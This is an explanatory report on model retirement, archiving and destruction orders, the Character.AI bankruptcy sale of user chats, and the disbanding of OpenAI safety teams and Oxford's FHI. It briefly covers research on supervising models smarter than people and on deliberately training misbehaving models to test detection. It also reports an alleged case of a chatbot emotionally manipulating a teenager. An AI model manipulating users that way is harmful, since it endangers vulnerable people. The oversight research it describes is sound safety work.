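The team found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from one of the three companies. Of these, 71.6% used at least one version that had been deprecated by 24 June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that had been shut down by then. As shares of all papers in the archive, the figures are about 20% and 10%.

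A deprecated model may still work for months, so the 34.3% is the better measure of the access researchers had already lost. That figure can include a paper that used ten models and lost access to only one. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models from the three companies were still available. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. The researchers had to assign many of the rest to a family such as GPT-4 and could not date nearly a third of all mentions, so they regard their totals as minimums.

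The June figures are already out of date. OpenAI had scheduled several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4 alone appeared in 6,513 of the papers.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 uses of language models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of cases, the model had been retired by the time of publication or was due to be within two years. Journals can take longer to publish a paper than a company takes to retire a model. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

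A finding can still be true after the model is lost, and other researchers can test the same claim on a different model. If it holds there, it is probably more useful than a result about one discontinued product. The loss matters more when the claim concerns the old model itself, such as whether it gave unsafe medical advice or had a particular bias, because nothing can substitute for the original weights.

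Dong and colleagues want every paper to report the exact version of each model, how the researchers accessed it and how others could repeat the work after the model is retired. For work that must stay reproducible, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This is hard to do in practice, and in their own study they extracted the model names with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI will remove from its API in January 2027.

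### What storage costs and how to check it

Storing a model's weights is cheap. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, one copy of the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 would cost about $375 a year. Storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years, with backup copies, would cost about $10,000 by one estimate, well under 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Keeping a model available to the public is far more expensive, because it occupies chips that could run a newer one. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

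Outsiders currently have to trust a company that says it has kept a model. A cryptographic method called proof of retrievability could let them check. When the company archives the weights, it divides the file into blocks and publishes a short fingerprint calculated from all of them. Later, a checker picks some blocks at random, and the company returns a proof that it can produce only if it still has those blocks. Some versions reveal nothing about the weights.

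The checker doesn't need to test the whole file. Suppose the company has lost 1% of the blocks. A test of 300 random blocks would miss the loss with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so it would catch the problem about 95% of the time. Repeating the test every few months would make a lasting loss very hard to hide.

But the method can't show that the file is the right one, since a company could register a file full of zeros and store it for decades. An independent auditor would have to examine the model when the company archives it, perhaps by running it on questions and comparing its answers with those the public version gave. The company would also need to keep the software that runs the model, since the weights are of little use without it.

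The technique already exists and is safer than giving a copy to an outside custodian, because it creates no new copy for anyone to steal. It lacks a company willing to use it and an auditor with access.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models built with data they obtained or used unlawfully. It reasoned that deleting only the data would let a company keep the benefit of breaking the law.

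In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts, along with any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The following year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

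These were fairly specialised systems, which a company could replace or do without. Destroying a large general model would cost much more and disrupt every customer who depended on it. A court might still order this in a copyright case, because US law allows infringing copies to be destroyed. The New York Times asked for such an order in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The request depends partly on whether weights count as copies of the training texts, which is unsettled.

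The FTC mostly checks deletion through paperwork. Everalbum had to confirm deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency can demand records and question staff, and it can go to court if a company breaks an order. Investigators can also look at storage logs and backups. A company that encrypts every copy of a model with the same key can make them all unreadable by destroying the key in front of witnesses.

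None of this proves that no other copy exists. A company can show that it has a file by answering questions about its contents, but no equivalent test can show that it doesn't have one. An employee could have made an unencrypted copy years earlier, or the company could have trained a newer model on the old one's answers. The threat of punishment still gives the company a strong reason to comply.

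An order to delete can also conflict with a duty to preserve. A company that expects a lawsuit normally has to keep relevant evidence, which may include the model that caused the alleged harm. If it deletes the model straight after an incident, investigators may never be able to reproduce what happened.

### Decommissioning standards

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. In a companion playbook, NIST suggests that they consider systems that depend on the old one, legal requirements to retain data and the needs of future investigations. It also recommends deciding where to store retired models and for how long, but leaves both decisions to each organisation, with no minimum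 or maximum storage period.

Frimpong proposes a more detailed procedure, the AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol. It has 13 steps and applies mainly to systems that help make decisions about people, such as those used in recruitment or fraud detection. An organisation would first define what triggers a withdrawal, then preserve the system's outputs and decision logs before anyone could lose or alter them. It would review past incidents, look for contaminated records and check whether staff could still do the work without the system. People harmed by earlier decisions would still be able to challenge them, and a named officer would be responsible for any remaining risk. Each step lists the documents an auditor should expect to find.

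The protocol does not require an organisation to keep or delete the model itself. This makes sense for a fraud-scoring system, because the records of its decisions usually matter more to the victims than the weights do. For a frontier model, however, the protocol omits the weights, which are the most dangerous thing left behind.

There is little evidence that the 13-step protocol works. Frimpong's two cases, Amazon's recruiting tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, illustrate the problem but don't test the solution. The Dutch case is much stronger, but it shows only that harm continued after the system was gone. To test whether the protocol reduces such harm, researchers would have to compare organisations that followed it with similar ones that did not.

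Frimpong also recognises that organisations have good reason to avoid the protocol, because documenting failures and naming a responsible officer creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue them. He therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and people who report honestly get some legal protection. Aviation has incident-reporting systems that work this way, but airlines and their regulators usually still exist after an accident, whereas a developer that has closed has no licence to lose or officer to name.

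## When an AI company fails or is sold

When an AI developer fails, its assets are usually sold. In the United States, the sale normally follows the Bankruptcy Code, a federal law designed mainly to pay creditors. Judges have had few chances to apply it to AI models, and *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide published by the law firm Morgan Lewis in June 2026, found virtually no earlier cases. The best-known one, the 2025 collapse of Builder.ai, mostly concerned alleged fraud, including exaggerated claims about the company's AI. In October 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It had AI models, millions of private conversations and a history of lawsuits involving children.

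### How a bankruptcy divides up an AI company

A failing company can file under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, in which a trustee sells everything and the company closes, or under Chapter 11, in which its managers usually stay in charge under a court's supervision. Either way, the first step is to identify the estate, which Section 541 defines as nearly every legal interest the company had on the day it filed. An AI company may own a fine-tuned model, license the base model it was built on, rent the computers that run it and hold data that partly belongs to other people.

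Section 363 allows a sale "free and clear", which means the buyer takes the assets without most old debts and claims. The company often signs a deal with an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price for an auction. If another bidder wins, the stalking horse may receive a fee as compensation.

Under section 365 the company can keep useful contracts, drop burdensome ones and often transfer a contract to the buyer even if the contract forbids it. But it generally can't transfer non-exclusive copyright and patent licences without the licensor's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, some courts, including the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, won't let a company keep such a licence even for its own use if it could not legally transfer it. A start-up that files for bankruptcy in Delaware and whose product depends on a licensed model might therefore need the licensor's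 permission to stay in business. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that the licensor can refuse permission or charge heavily for it.

A company can't sell personal information in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed for bankruptcy unless the court first appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and finds that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge. The judge must consider the ombudsman's report, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, but the ombudsman can't veto the sale.

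### Where weights, data and logs fall

Lawyers usually treat model weights as trade secrets because a developer's copyright in them is doubtful, as the dispute over LLaMA showed. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets but does not mention weights. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that a company in trouble may struggle to prove it kept its weights secret, because it has often already cut its security staff. If the weights are no longer secret, the buyer still gets a working file but may have no right to stop others from using their copies.

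The rights to a fine-tuned model depend partly on the licence for the base model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires a company to get separate permission if its products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. A small start-up can therefore build on Llama without asking, but a very large company that bought the start-up's model might have to negotiate with Meta, which could be its competitor.

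Training data is also often licensed on terms that forbid a transfer. If those licences end, it is unclear whether the buyer can still use a model trained on the data, and Spencer Fane notes that no court has decided the question.

The company normally controls its user logs, subject to privacy law and its own promises. It also has internal messages, code reviews and records of human feedback, which other developers may want as training text. These archives come closer to the staff's tacit knowledge than anything else a court can sell. They may also contain legal advice and other companies' secrets, so somebody has to read them before the sale, which can be hard to do in time because bankruptcies move quickly.

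### Character.AI and the deal with Google

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create chatbots with particular personalities that other people can talk to. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of their research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model technology. Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that Google paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its brand, service and models, and said it would make more use of outside models.

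In a hiring-and-licence deal, a larger company gets a start-up's key people and technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It hired two of the founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence. Inflection kept its models but turned to selling AI to businesses. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a programming tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product and remaining staff.

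A company can keep running a model after the people who trained it have gone, but the remaining staff will find it harder to work out why the model behaves badly, or to retrain it without making something else worse. I would not blame the Google deal for Character.AI's safety problems, though, because the death that led to the best-known lawsuit happened in February 2024, six months before the founders left.

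Megan Garcia filed that lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had manipulated him emotionally, drawn him into a sexualised relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, and several of the cases named Google, giving the families a second, much richer company to seek damages from. The companies settled in 2026.

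Character.AI had meanwhile added safeguards. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* also describes measures from 2026, including closer monitoring and help for users who expressed thoughts of self-harm.

KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that 46 states and territories were investigating Character.ai by the time of its bankruptcy, according to its chief executive's sworn declaration. He blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' fear of more lawsuits. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) adds that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

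### The auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise wind it down. It did not explain what would then happen to the models.

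Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and did not ask for users' chats. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the rest of the business. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

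Smirks and Pangs offered Character.AI $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The sale covered the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and internal risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Hong found nothing in the agreement that required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limited what it could do with the data (*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). Rijo reported that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the deal closed (*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

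In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their complaints. They said the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and could resell it without telling users or the court. They also said Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the judge or the states. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and argued that the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards that state consumer protection and chatbot laws require.

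According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, they wanted the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data as well as some files, and cited the Federal Trade Commission's earlier orders to delete models. Character.AI had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale and have those records examined. That seems reasonable, since nobody can decide which models to exclude without those records.

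The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The attorneys general quoted a line in the policy telling users that the company did not sell personal information for money.

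On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee named Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November, 13 days before the auction. Her review also covers AI-related assets and platform operations, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

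Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, more than three times the cash in its opening offer. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The winning bids total about $52 million before bankruptcy costs. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

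Under the announced terms, Smirks and Pangs will receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories so that those users can keep using the service. It will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. Character.AI denied reports that it was selling the information to a data buyer.

This is an improvement on the opening terms, but it may not cover everything the attorneys general asked for. They wanted to exclude chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are now adults. Accounts belonging to children who gave a false age may also count as adult accounts. The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded accounts, which will stay with a company that no longer has a platform.

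The announcement lists "AI models" among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will receive and doesn't exclude any because of their training data. In it, the buyer makes only a general commitment to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards" and doesn't promise to keep the restriction on under-18s or any particular kind of monitoring. The only employee the opening agreement required the buyer to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, so the buyer could get the models without any of the remaining engineers.

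### The 23andMe precedent

The closest precedent for selling such sensitive data is the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a home DNA testing company that held the genetic data of millions of customers. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and an ombudsman was appointed.

Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, won the auction together with a nonprofit, TTAM Research Institute. They offered $305 million, nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron's last bid, and agreed to new limits on how they would use the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). The court approved the sale.

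According to Baker Donelson, the court in the 23andMe case made two rulings. It held that state privacy laws still apply to a bankruptcy sale, which helps the attorneys general in the Character.AI case. It also held that the policy that counts is the formal one in force on the filing date, not other statements the company had made on its website. The second ruling could hurt Character.AI's users. When consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised that anything they shared would stay private. Under that ruling, the promise would probably not restrict the sale, though a state could still call it deceptive. The Delaware court doesn't have to follow either ruling.

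The 23andMe judge also had an easier choice than a future judge might, because the bidder that accepted new limits had offered the most money. The case doesn't show what a court would do if the safest buyer offered less.

### What the buyer inherits

A sale separates duties that had all belonged to one company. The table shows where they usually go.

| Duty or risk | After the sale |
|---|---|
| Compensation for past harm | Usually stays with the old company and whatever money it has |
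| Copyright claims over the buyer's own use of the model | Fall on the buyer |
| Consumer protection and chatbot laws | Apply to whoever runs the service |
| The old privacy policy | Binds the buyer if the sale terms or the court require it |
| Conditions in a base model's licence | Bind the buyer if the licence moves with the model |
| Rights of companies that already license the technology | Generally survive |
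| Voluntary safety promises | Lapse unless the buyer adopts them or the court writes them into the sale |

Buyers are most likely to misunderstand what "free and clear" means when it comes to copyright. Spencer Fane explains that a sale order can protect a buyer from claims about the old company's conduct, but not necessarily from claims about what the buyer does after the sale. If the old company trained a model on pirated books, the buyer could be sued for continuing to use that model.

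Existing licences may also let more than one company use the technology after a sale. A licensee of intellectual property can often keep its rights under section 365(n) even if the bankrupt company drops the contract. Google's 2024 licence to Character.AI's technology may well survive the sale, and Disney will also have a licence. Smirks and Pangs can change its own safeguards, but Google and Disney don't have to adopt the changes.

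Voluntary promises are the weakest item in the table. Character.AI chose in 2025 to end open-ended chats for minors, and a new owner could reverse that decision wherever the law permits. A buyer of Anthropic would likewise have no obvious duty to honour its promise to keep old models' weights. If a buyer repeats an old promise in its own name and then breaks it, regulators have a stronger case, because they can treat a broken public promise as deception.

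### Whether value for creditors is enough

The court has good reason to concentrate on money. Creditors include ordinary suppliers and people the company has harmed, and a low price leaves less for them. A buyer that wants to run a lawful service also has a reason to keep users' trust, since many would otherwise leave. The auction produced a much higher price while the terms for children's data became stricter. I can't tell how much of that was due to the attorneys general's objection, but they were at least able to make it in time.

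The sale process can also take account of more than price. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court-approved notice of the sale, refers to "higher or otherwise better offers". A company could argue that a slightly lower bid with strong privacy terms is better because it is less likely to lead to litigation. Bankruptcy judges are also not experts on AI safety, so it may be more sensible to let regulators enforce the law against whoever owns the model after the sale.

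People whom a model might harm in future are not creditors, so they have no claim to file and no lawyer representing them in the bankruptcy case. The rule on personal information protects users' names and chats, but no similar rule covers a model's dangerous abilities. If a bidder planned to remove a model's safeguards, and no other law prohibited it, the judge would have little clear basis for rejecting the highest offer.

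The speed of the process makes this worse. Character.AI's auction came only seven weeks after its filing. Jones accepts that the court has reason to hurry, because the assets lose value over time, but wants it to first establish how the models were built. A ruling that the sale should have excluded the weights would be much harder to carry out once a buyer has copied them and combined them with its own systems.

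I think the present system is adequate for most AI companies if the court protects personal data and gives objectors enough time. Their models will usually have free equivalents, so it matters less who buys the weights. But a frontier developer might own a model it had refused to release because of the model's hacking abilities, and that model could also be one of the estate's most valuable assets. The government can review some foreign purchases on national security grounds, but a US buyer could be just as careless. The judge in that case should get independent advice on the model's risks before the auction, much as the privacy ombudsman advises on personal data.

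### Weight escrow and wind-down plans

Software customers sometimes protect themselves through escrow. The supplier leaves a copy of its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. Baker Donelson reports that this kind of protection, including for model weights, is becoming more common as more suppliers fail.

Escrow could be very useful to a hospital whose staff depend on a small company's model. But the hospital would also need the means to run the model and someone to maintain it. An old copy would be of limited use, so the supplier has to update the deposit after each major change.

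Escrow can increase safety risks. It creates another copy to steal, and after release the customer runs the model without the supplier's monitoring. Contracts can limit what the customer does with the model, but someone has to check compliance. Escrow also carries a legal risk, because the Bankruptcy Code restricts clauses that take effect simply because a company becomes insolvent. A clause that releases the weights when the supplier stops providing the service is probably legally safer than one that depends on the bankruptcy filing.

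A developer could instruct the escrow agent to destroy a dangerous model if the company fails. The agent could delete its own copy, but the estate would still have the original, and creditors would object to destroying something they could sell. So although escrow works well for customers who might lose a service, it does little to keep a dangerous model from reaching the wrong buyer.

Wind-down plans are more promising for safety. Large US banks have to give regulators plans for closing in an orderly way if they fail, and nuclear plant operators have to set money aside for dismantling their plants. An AI developer's plan could specify who will monitor the models during a sale, who will cancel old passwords and which weights should go only to an approved custodian. It could also include bonuses for a few key engineers to stay until the handover, as is already common in corporate bankruptcies.

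The plan needs its own funding. Once a company files for bankruptcy, a voluntary promise to pay for monitoring competes with the claims of lawyers, suppliers and lenders. Money placed in a trust while the company was healthy would be harder for creditors to reach. The trust would not need to keep a large model running for years. In Character.AI's case, a modest fund could have paid someone to check the training records before the auction and look after the 2.1 million minors' accounts that the buyer isn't taking.

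## Disbanded safety teams and closed institutes

A company that closes a safety team and stays in business does not have to list what the team leaves behind, whereas a bankrupt company must list its assets before it can sell them. Outsiders have to piece together what happened to the team's work from job changes, published papers and promises that the company no longer mentions. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI, which disbanded three teams between May 2024 and early 2026. The Financial Times reported that it closed a fourth in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this.

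| Team | Where its tasks went | What is public | What lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams; a new head of alignment left within three months | Papers and code, including work on weak-to-strong generalisation | A pledge of 20% of computing power |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Economic research went to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment, the rest to unnamed teams | Policy papers and early safety reports on models | Its leader's advisory role, with no successor named |
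| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams; no named owner for their tasks | No papers or code named in reports of its closure | Its job of promoting the company's mission |
| Preparedness, from late 2023 | Separate leads for each type of risk, under the head of safety | A policy on dangerous capabilities, and tests with code | A promise to test specially fine-tuned versions of models |

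### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Before relying on it, they would need ways to supervise work that people can't easily check, and to search a model automatically for bad behaviour. They also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave and test whether their checks detected it.

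OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. Delivered evenly, the amount due by the time the team closed, about ten and a half months later, would have been

20% × 10.5 ÷ 48 ≈ 4.4%

of the July 2023 total. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year.

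Under that last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, but the group that was supposed to use the chips no longer existed. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have argued that computing used elsewhere counted. It did not respond to Kahn. There was no agreed way to measure the pledge, so nobody outside the company could show exactly how far short OpenAI fell.

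Superalignment had little power even though it was a separate team. Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five of them said the shortage of computing power got worse after the dispute over Altman, while another said the team had struggled from the start.

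Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever's departure became public. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other teams. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of broader research efforts (cited in Goldman and Kahn, 2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment but left for Anthropic in August.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Because of this change in priorities, some of Superalignment's work was probably left without a team to continue it. OpenAI still had a team testing for catastrophic risks, but the company had put less effort into the problem of models too capable for people to supervise. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, overstated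 the change when it concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

The team had also promised to share its results broadly, and OpenAI partly kept that promise after disbanding the team. In June 2024, it published the team's research on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, along with code.

### What happened to weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's best-known paper, published in December 2023, examined whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. People might face this problem when supervising AI systems that understand a task better than they do. Since no such systems were available to test, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

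They first trained the small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-4 on the correct answers, which gave them an upper limit. They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (upper limit − weak supervisor's score)

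Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, GPT-4 trained on correct answers gets 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's labels gets 84%. The model trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered 24 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 80% of the gap. If it had copied the supervisor's mistakes, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on a set of language tasks when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

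The experiment showed that GPT-4, which had no reason to resist, could learn what a task required from flawed labels. That is a narrower result than Kahn's description of the paper as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The researchers pointed out that GPT-4 may have learned many of these tasks from human writing during its original training. A future model might get less help of that kind, and human errors might be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

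This research was easy to continue elsewhere. OpenAI had published a version of the code that worked with public models and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on related problems. Later in May 2024, Leike joined Anthropic and named weak-to-strong generalisation as one of three subjects for his new team.

In April 2026, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic reported a further experiment that was close to Superalignment's original plan for an automated researcher. Copies of its Claude model worked on the problem themselves. Human researchers had recovered about a quarter of the gap between two small open-weight models in a week, and Claude recovered nearly all of it. But one of Claude's methods brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a much larger model.

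Outsiders can apply the method to other models, but they still can't fully repeat the original experiment because it used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. OpenAI has since shut down the public GPT-4 as well. Leike could take the research question and his experience to Anthropic, but not the model that produced the main result.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits this team and the policy team he led before it with starting OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and driving the company's first several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

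When he left in October 2024, Brundage said where some of the work would go, a detail most such announcements omit. The economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI distributed the rest of the staff among other teams, and Brundage did not say what would happen to their projects.

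A paper on levels of AI capability was among those left without a clear future, though Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI could still publish it. He accepted that companies need some limits on what staff publish, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but he had come to find them too restrictive. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him on tests for dangerous capabilities and on the possible sentience of AI systems, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue such work inside the company.

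The projects that went to Achiam did not stay with him for long. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He too had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A project that passed from Brundage to Achiam in late 2024 had lost two teams and two leaders in under two years. Somebody may still be working on it, but outsiders have no named person to contact.

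Mission Alignment's closure may have mattered less than the others. The team's stated job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is hard to turn into specific tasks, and a company could drop that work without stopping any tests.

### Safety moves under research, and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches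 (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, had already changed several times. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, reported in April 2025 that the team's head had left, the second to do so in under a year. OpenAI said then that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff. In early 2026 it hired another head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro.

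The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior people in other teams responsibility for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI responded on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's understanding, in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), was that only the team's leadership had changed, with Scandinaro no longer in charge. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response to *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

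In both accounts, different leaders are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether people organised this way still form a team. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team still had the whole picture. Jain may have it, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work and reports to an executive who runs research.

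The members of the Safety Advisory Group could also see across all the risks. Under OpenAI's policy, the group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The April 2025 version of the policy did not name the group's members. OpenAI told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had chaired the group for two months and that the chair would rotate every year, so her term should have ended in early 2026. She left the company that July. Axios reported her exit but didn't say who chairs the group now.

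That same version of the policy dropped OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to do better in risky areas such as biological engineering. Such tests give a better idea of what a determined misuser could achieve. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the policy updated but criticised the company for quietly reducing its commitments. The people who might have done the tests still worked at OpenAI when it dropped the promise.

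### The Future of Humanity Institute

A research institute outside industry can close for non-commercial reasons. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. Its backers included Open Philanthropy, which in 2018 recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring.

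The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which barred it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020. The faculty then decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

Anders Sandberg, one of the longest-serving researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote a final report on what the institute had done and learned. In it, he acknowledges that FHI put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. The report is unusually useful to later groups because it explains what went wrong as well as listing publications. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its Superalignment team.

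Most of FHI's work was already public in books and papers, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Some of its researchers had left before it closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which started inside FHI, became independent in 2021. Stuart Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI, and Owain Evans started the research group Truthful AI. Bostrom set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative after the closure, while Ord continued to work on AI governance at Oxford. Brundage had been a researcher at FHI before he joined OpenAI.

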